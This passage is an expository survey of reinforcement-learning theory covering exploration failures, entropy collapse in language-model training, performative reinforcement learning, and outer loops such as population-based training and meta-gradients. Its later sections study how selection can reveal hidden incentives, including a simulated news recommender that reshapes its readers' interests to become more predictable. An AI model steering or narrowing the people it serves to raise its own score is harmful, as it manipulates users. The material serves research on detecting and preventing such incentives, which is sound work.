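The problem can be worse with many arms. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) considers two nearly equal arms among many much worse ones. As the policy abandons the bad arms, the probabilities of the two good ones rise, but whichever gets ahead by chance gets further ahead. By the time the bad arms are gone, the policy has in effect chosen between the good ones at random. To avoid this, the step size may have to be as small as the square of the gap between the two good arms' average rewards (about 0.0001 for a gap of 0.01).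 Otherwise the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of pulls over a very long horizon, although the method still learns eventually.

That lower bound is for a continuous-time approximation, but Lattimore's simulations with ordinary updates show the same pattern. His follow-up, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), proves that sufficiently small steps keep regret low in discrete time. The loss in his example is also mild, because a policy stuck on the second-best arm gives up only the small gap between that arm and the best one on each pull.

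Learning can also be slow because skills compete for the same parameters. Schaul and colleagues show this in a bandit with two situations and a shared parameter. If the policy succeeds half the time in each situation, their equations give a rate of improvement of 0.125. If it succeeds 99% of the time in one and 1% in the other, total performance is the same but the rate is about 0.0002, over 600 times slower. When they mixed 10% random actions into the policy's behaviour, the learning signal no longer vanished at zero performance.

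All of these proofs are for bandits. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) goes a little further, to policies whose logits are weighted sums of features, if the features meet certain conditions. This setting is still much simpler than training a large neural network.

### Language models that stop exploring

For language models, the usual measure of exploration is *entropy*, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many options and zero when it puts all of it on one. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has about 0.06. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many policy-gradient algorithms for language models naturally reduce entropy during training, which leaves the policy less and less able to explore.

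*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training with reinforcement learning, reports a search agent whose entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which point it had stopped exploring. If those figures use natural logarithms, that drop cuts the effective number of different 100-token answers from around 150 million to about 1,100.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists proposed reasons why training may settle on less reward than it could get, including biases from PPO's clipping, the model's architecture and noise that accumulates over long training. With a 20% clipping limit, for example, one batch can raise an action's probability from 1% to only about 1.2%, so a promising but rare answer needs many batches to catch up with more common ones.

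Falling entropy isn't bad in itself. A policy that has found the best arm should pull it nearly every time, which brings its entropy close to zero. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, therefore diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling after reward has levelled off. It then goes back to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes training with smaller steps and a larger entropy bonus.

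An empirical formula from Cui and colleagues, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites, relates performance R to entropy H by R = −a·exp(H) + b, so performance improves as entropy falls and reaches a ceiling of b − a when none is left. The formula seems to describe only training in which nothing is done to preserve entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a run that kept entropy near its level before training. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, kept improving and overtook that of a model trained without the constraint, whose entropy had collapsed. This is good evidence that the unconstrained loop stopped short of reward it could have had. Petrenko and colleagues likewise found that models which kept their entropy performed better at the end and remained easier to train on new tasks.

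### Exploring on purpose

Some bandit algorithms explore deliberately. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm tracks each arm's average reward and how often it has pulled that arm. It then pulls the arm whose average reward plus an uncertainty bonus is highest. In a standard version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number for that arm.

Suppose each pull of either arm gives a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1. The better arm has been pulled once and gave 0, while the worse arm has averaged 0.5 over nine pulls. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average. The better arm scores 0 + 2.15 and the worse arm 0.5 + 0.72, so UCB pulls the better arm again. An arm's bonus grows while the algorithm pulls the other arm. In REINFORCE without a baseline, by contrast, every rewarded pull of one arm makes the algorithm less likely to pull the other.

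The extra pull may reduce reward now, but what the learner finds out from it can improve every later choice. This resembles gnawing the wall, except that the benefit comes through the learner's knowledge instead of the maze. In the two-batch derivative, this benefit belongs to the omitted bracket containing dθ₂/dθ₁, so the policy gradient never makes an action more likely because of what the learner would find out. Plain softmax keeps trying other arms only because its probabilities concentrate slowly on one arm, and it would do so even if everyone already knew that the other arms were worthless.

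UCB also has limited foresight. It would make the same exploratory pull on the last round, when there is no later choice to improve. Its designers worked out in advance that exploring leads to more reward later, and wrote a rule that usually makes the right choice.

An entropy bonus is a cruder rule, because it rewards variety regardless of how much the learner already knows. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that an entropy term with a fixed weight isn't enough to prevent collapse in language models. It also describes methods closer to UCB, which give a bonus to final answers the model has rarely produced. In those methods, developers add the incentive to explore to the objective by hand.

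A loop that gets stuck may still be steering, since a system can pursue something and be bad at it. But steering requires that the loop's behaviour would change if the rewards changed. If the good arm began to pay 1,000 instead of 1 in the natural-gradient run that has pulled the worse arm 100 times, the run would almost certainly carry on as before, because it wouldn't pull the good arm. If the worse arm began to pay −1, the run would return to even odds within about fifty pulls. So the loop still responds to reward, but in practice only for actions it still samples.

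The same limit applies to the mouse whose cheese has moved. If its policy has stopped exploring and the learner uses no baseline, every trip to the old corner earns 0 and produces no update. The training loop still runs, but it keeps sending the mouse to the empty corner, as a frozen policy would.

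## When the environment itself responds to each new policy

In the bandits so far, each arm's reward rate stayed the same whatever the policy did, so a loop could settle on too little reward only by trying the better arm too rarely. If the rewards depend on the policy, a loop can try every action, estimate every reward correctly, follow each gradient exactly and still finish with less reward than it started with.

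Many real environments respond to the program acting in them. A traffic app that reports a clear road sends drivers onto it. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. Both examples come from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, *Performative Prediction*. Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of such predictions for supervised learning.

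### Stable policies and optimal policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to policies. In its model, deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π) with its own rewards and transition probabilities. The states, actions and starting distribution stay the same. V(π, π′) denotes the expected return of policy π in the environment that π′ produces.

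A policy π is *performatively optimal* if it maximizes V(π, π), which evaluates each policy in the environment it would produce. A policy π is *performatively stable* if no policy π′ makes V(π′, π) higher than V(π, π), where every policy is evaluated in the environment that π produces.

Retraining stops changing the policy once it is stable, because the learner can find no better policy in the data that policy produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers. They also explain that optimality is harder to certify than stability, because data gathered under one model generally give no information about how another model would perform after its own deployment.

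### Good updates that lower reward

Mandal and colleagues show with a single state and two actions that a stable policy can be worse than an optimal one. Let θ be the probability of action a. Action a pays 1/2 − εθ and action b pays 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. One can picture a farmer who sows a share θ of the land with clover and the rest with wheat. Clover enriches the soil for wheat, and growing more of it lowers its price. The average payment is

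θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ²

The average is highest at θ = 1/4, where it equals 0.525 if ε = 0.2. But whenever there is any clover, wheat pays 2εθ more than clover does. At θ = 0.1, for instance, clover pays 0.48 and wheat pays 0.52, for an average of 0.516. A learner that compares the two crops will therefore cut back on clover. At θ = 0 both crops pay 0.5 and the learner has no reason to change, so all wheat is the only stable policy.

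Here is a run that starts at the best policy and lowers θ by 0.05 at a time:

| Change in θ | Average before the update | New policy in the old environment | New policy after the environment responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 to 0.20 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| 0.20 to 0.15 | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.521 |
| 0.15 to 0.10 | 0.521 | 0.524 | 0.516 |
| 0.10 to 0.05 | 0.516 | 0.518 | 0.509 |
| 0.05 to 0 | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.500 |

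Each update would raise the farmer's income if the environment stayed as it was, but the environment responds and the farmer ends up poorer. A learner that retrained fully each time would switch to all wheat in one step, expecting 0.55 and getting 0.5. A softmax policy gradient with α = 2 moves in the same direction much more slowly, taking about 70 average updates to get from 0.25 to 0.10 and more than 6,000 further updates to reach 0.01.

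Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the result of deploying a new model into how well it does in current conditions and how much better or worse it makes those conditions. They call improving the first *learning* and improving the second *steering*. *Performative Power* (2022) notes that the distinction applies to optimization objectives in general, so it also applies to reward. In the first row of the table, the update gains 0.005 in the old environment and loses 0.006 to the environment's response. In the fourth row, it gains 0.002 and loses 0.009. The ordinary policy gradient is computed only from how well the policy does in the current environment.

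The farmer loses only about 5% this way, and Mandal and colleagues prove that the gap between stable and optimal policies shrinks to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive to the policy. The gap may not be small when the environment is more sensitive. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that stable solutions can be far from optimal in performative prediction.

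### Where retraining ends up

Retraining may not settle, since each new policy changes the environment that the next one has to suit. Mandal and colleagues prove that it does settle if the rewards and transitions change at most in proportion to the change in the policy, and if the learner's objective includes a penalty, with weight λ, for concentrating on a few combinations of state and action.

The proof requires a penalty so large that the learner would hardly be pursuing reward. With ten states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a sensitivity of 0.01 for rewards and no effect on transitions, the theorem requires λ above about 76,000. The penalty is then at least 95,000, while the discounted rewards can add up to no more than 10 if each is at most 1.

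The experiments needed a far smaller λ. Mandal and colleagues used a gridworld, a small world of square cells, where a learner proposes moves for a shared character and other agents can override them at a penalty. The other agents adapt to each new policy. With λ = 1, retraining converged when they adapted smoothly and failed when their behaviour switched too sharply. Gradient updates also converged if the steps were small, but diverged if they were large. The gradient method in these results adjusts how often each combination of state and action occurs, rather than a network's parameters. Mandal and colleagues caution that standard policy gradients might not reach a stable point in a changing environment, although they do in the farmer's case.

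*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) examines what still holds when the environment may respond in any way, including abruptly. It considers mixtures of policies, where the learner draws one policy at random for each episode and the environment responds to the one drawn. A mixture is *globally stable* if no single alternative policy would have a higher average return across the environments that the mixture's policies produce. For *local stability*, the comparison weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it, rather than by how often the alternative would. For a single policy, local stability means that no small change to the policy would raise its return to first order if the environment stayed fixed.

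Local stability requires no assumptions about how the environment responds. Mandal's algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η w(s) Q(s, a)), where η is a step size, w(s) is how often the policy visits the state and Q(s, a) is the expected return from the action. The same product of visits and returns appears in the policy gradient theorem, so the algorithm is closely related to the ordinary policy gradient and, like it, does not account for the environment's response. The mixture of all the policies deployed over T rounds approaches local stability at a rate of 1/√T. This can be slow. For ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the gap falls to 0.1 only after about seven million rounds.

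Global stability can be impossible, as Mandal's counterexample shows. It amounts to a row of rooms that the mouse must cross to reach the cheese. Suppose there are ten rooms, each with a left and a right door. In maze A, the left doors are safe and each right door ends the trip 20% of the time. Maze B reverses this. Each policy faces whichever maze it would do worse in.

Suppose the mouse chooses almost evenly between left and right. On half its trips it leans very slightly left, which brings up maze B, and on the other half it leans very slightly right, which brings up maze A. It gets through each room about 90% of the time and reaches the cheese on about 35% of trips. Always going left in one room would be safe 100% of the time in maze A and 80% of the time in maze B, which averages to the same 90%, so no change in a single room helps. But going left in all ten rooms would succeed every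 time in maze A and 11% of the time in maze B, an average of 55%. The mixture is therefore locally stable but not globally stable, and Mandal proves that every other mixture also falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

The mouse couldn't collect that 55%, though, because if it went left every time, it would always face maze B and succeed on 11% of trips. Choosing evenly is the best any policy can do here. Local and global stability both compare policies in environments that the alternatives didn't produce, so neither measures how much reward is lost in a loop.

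Mandal obtains approximate global stability if policies can move the transition probabilities only within a limited range, but the remaining gap may be large. With a range of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee allows a gap of up to 9 when the highest possible return is 10. He also proves that, with a limited number of trajectories, no algorithm can avoid a gap proportional to the range. For the same figures, that unavoidable gap is only about 0.01, so the smallest achievable gap could be almost anywhere between 0.01 and 9.

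### Counting the response

The earlier derivation of the policy gradient held the transition probabilities and the return of each trajectory fixed. In a responsive environment both depend on θ. Differentiating the expected return now gives

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ (∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇log P_θ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)) + Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The term with π_θ is the ordinary policy gradient. The term with P_θ credits the policy for making good transitions more likely, and the term with r_θ credits it for raising the rewards themselves. Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this formula in *Performative Policy Gradient* and build an algorithm on it.

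The farmer's problem has only one state, so the transition term is zero. As θ rises, clover's payment falls at rate ε and wheat's rises at rate ε, which changes the average payment at rate ε(1 − 2θ). At θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the ordinary slope is −0.04 and the environment's response adds 0.16. The total is 0.12, so the learner plants more clover. At θ = 0.25, the two parts are −0.1 and 0.1, which cancel, so the learner stops at the optimal policy.

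The mouse at the fork can also illustrate the transition term. The crumb on the left is worth 0.2, and the cheese on the right is worth 0.9 after discounting. Suppose brush grows across the right-hand passage and only traffic keeps it down. If the mouse turns right on a share q of its trips, it gets through with probability q, and otherwise eats nothing. Its expected return is then 0.9q² + 0.2(1 − q). The ordinary slope with respect to q is 0.9q − 0.2, and the transition term adds another 0.9q. At q = 0.15 the ordinary slope is −0.065, so following it would make the mouse turn right less often. The full slope is 0.07, so following that instead would make the mouse turn right more often and clear the brush.

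Always turning left and always turning right are both stable here, with returns of 0.2 and 0.9 respectively. Below q = 0.11, even the full gradient, which includes the environment's response, points toward the crumb. Including that response can change which way the learner moves from a given starting point, but the method is still local.

To use the formula, the learner must know, or have a model of, how the rewards and transitions change with the policy. Basu and colleagues also assume that these changes are smooth. They say in the abstract that the algorithm converges to performatively optimal policies, but their theorems allow for a remaining gap. For the family of environments they analyse most closely, the allowed gap is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. This guarantee is very weak. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the allowed gap is 10 on a scale from −10 to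 10.

The experiment is more encouraging. Over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds, the algorithm reached an average return of about 18, or 11 with an entropy bonus, while two retraining methods improved little or not at all. One of the retraining methods had settled on nearly identical successive policies, with a return near 0. However, both retraining methods look for stable policies, and the experiment didn't include an ordinary policy gradient, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the two added terms. Basu and colleagues also point out that the gridworld is the only benchmark available for this kind of problem.

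A learner can do without the formula if it can run experiments. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) deploy pairs of policies, altered slightly from the current one in opposite directions, and compare their returns. The farmer could try θ = 0.11 and θ = 0.09. After the soil and the prices have adjusted, the averages are 0.51716 and 0.51476. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives 0.12, the full slope. Comparing the same two policies before anything had adjusted would give −0.04, the ordinary slope, so the result depends on how long the learner waits before measuring.

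Chen and Huang prove that their method gets as close as desired to the performatively optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly, every state comes up often enough, and an entropy bonus outweighs the environment's sensitivity. The number of policies to evaluate grows roughly as the fourth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error requires about 16 times as many. Their simulation, with five states and four actions, used 2,000 evaluations for each of 401 updates. On a website, each evaluation would mean deploying a policy and waiting for people to adapt.

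In that simulation, the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. If the policy chooses evenly among the four actions, each has a reward of 0.25, so none is better than the others. Retraining started from this policy and never changed it. Chen and Huang's algorithm did find better policies, which exist because always taking the same action in a given state raises the reward to 1.

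But the simulation falls outside their theorem. Under the theorem's conditions, a policy with zero full gradient would already be optimal. In the simulation, the full gradient is also zero at the even policy, by symmetry, yet that policy scores about 18.9 including the entropy bonus, while a fully committed one scores 20. The algorithm can leave the even policy because each of its steps moves toward some action, even if the estimates favour that action only slightly. So the simulation is good evidence that retraining can get stuck at a stable policy, but weaker evidence that a learner escapes by estimating the full gradient.

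### Changing the environment and choosing the change

The farmer's ordinary training loop has a large effect on its environment, because it exhausts the soil. We can test whether it steers the soil or only influences it by keeping the payments at θ = 0.1 the same (0.48 for clover and 0.52 for wheat) and reversing the soil's response, so that more clover would now raise clover's payment and lower wheat's. The ordinary slope is still −0.04, because the learner computes it from current payments, but the full slope goes from 0.12 to −0.20. A loop that uses the full gradient plants more clover when clover improves the environment and less when clover harms it, while the ordinary loop makes the same update in both cases.

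By the definition of steering, then, the ordinary loop changes a responsive environment without choosing the change for its reward, while a loop with the added terms does choose it. In the terms of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, the incentive to improve the soil is present and the ordinary learner leaves it hidden. (A gradient isn't the only way to bring it out. Population-based training, which compares whole learners by their results, can also reward one for the environment it has produced.)

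In the model of Mandal and colleagues, the environment depends only on the policy now in use, so a hole that the mouse gnawed in a wall would close as soon as the mouse stopped gnawing. The performative gradient therefore covers only effects that last as long as the policy does. It leaves out a lasting hole, which is an effect of one batch on later ones. The two-batch derivative included such effects, and the ordinary gradient omitted them.

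### Environments that respond slowly

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets each environment depend on the previous one as well as on the current policy. People who use a live product, for example, tend to adjust to a new version over time. The paper still assumes that, if the policy stayed the same, the environment would eventually settle into a state that doesn't depend on where it started, so it too leaves out permanent changes such as holes.

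When the environment responds slowly, a harmful update looks good for longer. Suppose clover pays 1/2 − εe and wheat pays 1/2 + εe, where e is the soil's running record of past clover. After each round, e moves 15% of the way toward the current θ. (Basu and colleagues use the same kind of rule for a bank whose approval rate gradually changes the average credit score of its applicants.) A farmer who has long kept θ at 0.25 earns 0.525 a round. Switching to all wheat earns 0.550, 0.543, 0.536, 0.531 and 0.526 over the next five rounds, and income falls below 0.525 only in the sixth. In a trial of fewer than six rounds, the switch would look like an improvement.

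One remedy is to hold each policy for several rounds and retrain only on data from the last of them. Rank and colleagues analyse this method and add one that also uses data from the earlier rounds, with more weight on the recent ones. In a gridworld where a second agent changed its behaviour gradually, the mixed method settled fastest at both response speeds in their main comparison. This is progress only toward stable policies. Waiting gives the learner an accurate picture of the environment its policy has produced, but retraining still doesn't test whether a different policy would have produced a better environment.

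The other remedy is to lengthen the episode. If e counts as part of the state, the environment's rules are fixed again, because the same e and action always lead to the same probabilities for what comes next. The environment's response is then a delayed consequence of earlier actions, so an ordinary policy gradient can credit those actions for it, as it could credit gnawing in the two-trip episode.

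Suppose every episode starts with e = 0.1 and the policy is at θ = 0.1. For simpler arithmetic, let e now move halfway toward θ after each round, and leave later rewards undiscounted. If an episode lasts one round, the slope of the return is −0.04 and training reduces clover planting. The second round adds 0.04 to the slope, so with two rounds the slope is exactly zero. The third adds 0.08, and with three or more rounds training increases clover planting, which is steering within an episode.

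The ordinary gradient can credit the policy for the environment's response only if the policy's actions cause that response. If a rival read the policy's parameters and adjusted before the first move, the rewards would change without any action having caused the change. The ordinary gradient would give the policy no credit for that change, however long the episode, but the performative gradient would.

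## When a second process selects among learners

Adding terms to the policy gradient or lengthening the episode can make training take account of a policy's effects on later batches. A developer can get much the same result without changing the reward, the formula or the episode, by running several learners side by side and periodically overwriting the worst with copies of the best. Suppose twenty mice train this way, each in its own maze, and nobody repairs the walls. No mouse's own updates credit gnawing for the shorter routes it opens in later batches. But the mice that happened to gnaw early will have short routes by the time they are compared, so the copying favours policies that gnaw.

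An *outer loop* is a process that selects or adjusts learners by their results over many updates. The learners' own updates are the *inner loop*. Developers mostly add outer loops to speed up training or tune its settings. Krueger and colleagues asked what happens when an outer loop is added to a learner that is supposed to ignore the future.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Auto-induced distributional shift can be good. An effective collision alarm changes what drivers do, which makes its own predictions false. In reinforcement learning, moving toward better states is usually the goal. A recommender that makes its audience more predictable is a problem because its developer wanted it to get better at predicting instead.

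An incentive for some behaviour can exist but be hidden from the learner. Krueger and colleagues call it *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click won't respond to the incentive to drive off unpredictable users. Adding an outer loop might reveal that incentive, but the recommender may still not pursue it, because it may be too hard to learn which recommendations drive those users away.

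If a large system does not steer its users, that is weak evidence that the incentive is hidden from it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", environments so small that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

In the reinforcement learning test, a policy plays a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the same policy one step earlier. On each step it cooperates or defects, and the reward depends on that choice and the previous one:

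| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, but cooperating raises the next step's reward by 1. Constant defection earns −1/2 a step and constant cooperation earns 0. The policy's one parameter sets its probability p of cooperating, and the policy doesn't observe its previous action. With p fixed, its average reward is (p − 1)/2 a step.

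The inner learner is REINFORCE with a discount factor γ of 0, so it credits each action only with the reward on the same step. The slope of that reward with respect to p is −1/2, so training pushes p down. Crediting the next step as well would add γ to the slope, so any discount factor above 0.5 would push p up. Constant defection is the performatively stable policy here, and constant cooperation is the optimal one. On their own, these learners almost never ended up cooperating, as a developer who set γ to 0 would expect.

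Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, or PBT, a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Every T steps, PBT overwrites the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20%, including their parameters. It then randomly perturbs each learner's settings, which in this test meant only the step size. Many of the populations now cooperated, although the rewards and the inner learner had not changed. Cooperation was more common in larger populations and when T was smaller.

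With short intervals, selection by PBT favours cooperation, with a good deal of noise, even though defecting earns a higher reward on any single step. PBT scored each learner only on the reward from the last step of the interval, but that reward also depends on the action taken one step earlier, which the same policy chose. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 on the last step, while one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45.

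Krueger and colleagues sketch an example with T = 1 and five learners that never update by themselves. All five cooperate until learner 1 suddenly switches to defecting. PBT replaces one learner per step:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A copy of 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A copy of 2 replaces 1 |
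| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces 2 |

Defection spreads to one more learner, which briefly profits from its predecessor's cooperation, and then it dies out. (Krueger and colleagues say the cycle repeats after the second step. By the third step, though, both defectors are paying for their own defections, and the cooperators outscore them.)

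With the inner loop switched on, PBT pushes cooperation up while the learners' own updates push it down. If someone turned PBT off, average updates with a step size of 0.1 would take a policy from 90% cooperation to 50% in about 270 steps.

### Horizon or correlation

PBT could be producing cooperation because it judges learners over a longer period than the inner loop does, or because it picks up the correlation between a policy and the state that policy has left behind. Krueger and colleagues ran a control for each explanation.

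For the first, they replaced PBT with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the last T steps. This outer loop produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1, which fits the arithmetic. Over T steps, each cooperative action subtracts 1/2 from the total, and each one except the last adds 1 on the following step, so the slope of the total with respect to p is T/2 − 1. That is −1/2 for one step, zero for two and 4 for ten. This is the clearest result in the paper, because the same algorithm with the same rewards cooperates or defects depending on the value someone chooses for T.

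The second control used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues again set the discount factor to 0, used simple averages of past rewards as the estimates, and had the learner take a random action 10% of the time. In three of the five runs shown in the main paper, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It mostly cooperated in ten of 30 runs, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same behaviour.

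This happens because of when the learner gathers its data. A single defection after a period of cooperation earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting. Once that average is higher than the one for cooperating, the learner defects repeatedly and earns −1/2 each time, which lowers the average again. Since many defections come in such streaks, the average for defecting includes the lower rewards caused by earlier defections. In the cooperating runs, both averages stayed around −0.07.

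This learner would defect if its previous action had no effect on reward, so its cooperation does depend on the later payoff. But to get it to cooperate, Krueger and colleagues gave it one invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2, and set the first state as if it had just cooperated. Without a setup like this, it always learned to defect.

A supervised version of the test gave similar results for PBT. A learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for the current round is zero for each. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first will be zero in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next round's error. Learners trained with plain gradient descent kept guessing near zero, while large PBT populations often moved to guessing above 0.5 for the second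 number.

### Simulated readers and swapped environments

The recommender experiment is closer to something a company might run, though still crude. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article the current reader will click, and the site puts that article at the top. Readers of the same type then become more or less likely to come back, depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in its topic grows. The readers therefore change no matter what the learner does, and the experiment tests whether an outer loop makes them change more.

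The experiment used 20 learners, a PBT interval of 10 steps, and 20 trials with and without PBT from matched random seeds. PBT only copied networks here, choosing them by accuracy. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and the interests ended further from where they began. The readership typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

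A more accurate recommender might change its readers more even without PBT, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the amount of change at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with more change above 60% accuracy and less change below it. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. This comparison doesn't fully settle the matter, because accuracy is partly a result of the change, since a site with only one type of reader left is easy to predict whatever caused the change.

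Their proposed fix is *context swapping*. With N learners and N copies of the environment, every learner moves to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but a rival moves into the improved environment and gets the 1, so the cooperator does worse when the learners are compared. Likewise, a mouse that gnaws a hole would be helping the next mouse.

In both unit tests, swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly what it was without PBT, except in small populations with short intervals, where ten learners compared after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In every run, swapping also stopped Q-learning from cooperating. In the news simulation, however, it had no significant effect on how much or how fast PBT populations changed their readers, and without PBT it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies become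 different from one another, so a good recommendation on one site can be a bad one on the next. That seems a serious limit, since real groups of users also differ.

All of this evidence dates from 2020 and comes from one-parameter policies, a two-number guessing game and a simulated website. It shows that an outer loop can bring out an incentive that stays hidden under the inner loop alone. It gives little indication of how often that happens in large systems, where selection is noisier and the useful long-term behaviour may be hard to find by chance. Much of the other research on outer loops has focused on making them stronger.

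### Learning through the next update

PBT finds out what works over several updates by trying things and copying the winners. Other methods calculate it. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, write the inner update as θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η), where τ is the data and η stands for settings such as the discount factor. They then measure the return J′ of the updated policy on fresh data and apply the chain rule:

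dJ′/dη = ∂J′/∂θ′ × dθ′/dη

The right-hand side multiplies the effect of the new parameters on later performance by the effect of the settings on the new parameters.

In the mouse example, a learner that starts from even odds with α = 2 and γ = 0 moves toward the crumb. Suppose an outer loop evaluates the updated policy with a discount factor of 0.9. Raising γ by a small amount raises the updated logit difference by half that amount, and the outer return rises by about 0.175 per unit of logit difference. The meta-gradient is therefore about 0.09, and the outer loop increases γ. Once γ passes 0.2, the inner learner starts to favour the cheese, even though the reward is unchanged.

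Xu and colleagues got record results this way on 57 Atari games. They usually looked only a short way ahead, but they note that the outer objective could span many episodes. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) passes the gradient back through a whole sequence of updates to learn the target of the inner update. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) let a neural network define the entire learning rule. A large population of agents trained with the shared rule, each in its own environment, and the meta-gradient adjusted the rule to improve their performance. The learned rule outperformed many hand-designed rules, including on games not used in the search. Those games reset, so this outer loop favours rules that train policies well and doesn't reward lasting changes to a game.

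A gradient can also credit the *actions* in one batch with the return in the next. This matters in meta-reinforcement learning, where the aim is a policy that becomes good at a new task after one or a few updates. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, start from MAML, an earlier method that looks for parameters from which an update works well. They add a term to get E-MAML:

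R(τ′) × [∇log π_θ′(τ′) + ∇log π_θ(τ)]

Here τ is the trajectory before the update and τ′ the one after it. The first term is MAML's. It adjusts the starting parameters so that the update leads to a better final policy, with the data for the update taken as given. The added second term makes the actions in τ more likely if the return of τ′ was high.

Suppose the mouse spends its first trip looking down side passages and finds nothing to eat. REINFORCE doesn't reinforce that trip, because it earned no reward. E-MAML reinforces the looking if the update from the first trip leads to a good second trip. Stadie and colleagues hoped the term would encourage exploration for this reason, though they call that interpretation an open question. In a gridworld with changing rules, E-MAML improved faster than MAML, but MAML eventually reached a comparable level.

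The added term credits a first trip for improving a second, however it does so. In a maze that nobody repairs, a first trip spent gnawing through the wall would be credited with 0.590 from the second trip through the hole, while a first trip that left the wall alone would be credited with 0.314. The experiments gave learners no chance to improve a second trip this way. But a developer who used this term to get better exploration, on a system whose environment carried over between updates, would also be rewarding lasting changes to that environment.

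### Shaping another learner

For some learners, the part of the environment that lasts is another learner. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, a method known as LOLA, have each learner maximise the return it would get after the other learner's next update. If V¹ and V² are the two returns, δ and η the two step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the gradients with respect to each learner's parameters, learner 1 changes its parameters by

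δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first part is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₂V¹ is how much learner 1's return depends on learner 2's parameters, and ∇₁∇₂V² is how learner 1 can change the direction of learner 2's update. This second part corresponds to the bracket containing de₂/dθ₁ in the two-batch derivative, with learner 2's parameters in place of e. Learner 1 is therefore designed to steer learner 2's training across updates.

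Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two learners. Ordinary learners settled on mutual defection, while two LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other's last move) and so mostly cooperated. The extra term let each learner take into account that its own pattern of play was training the other.

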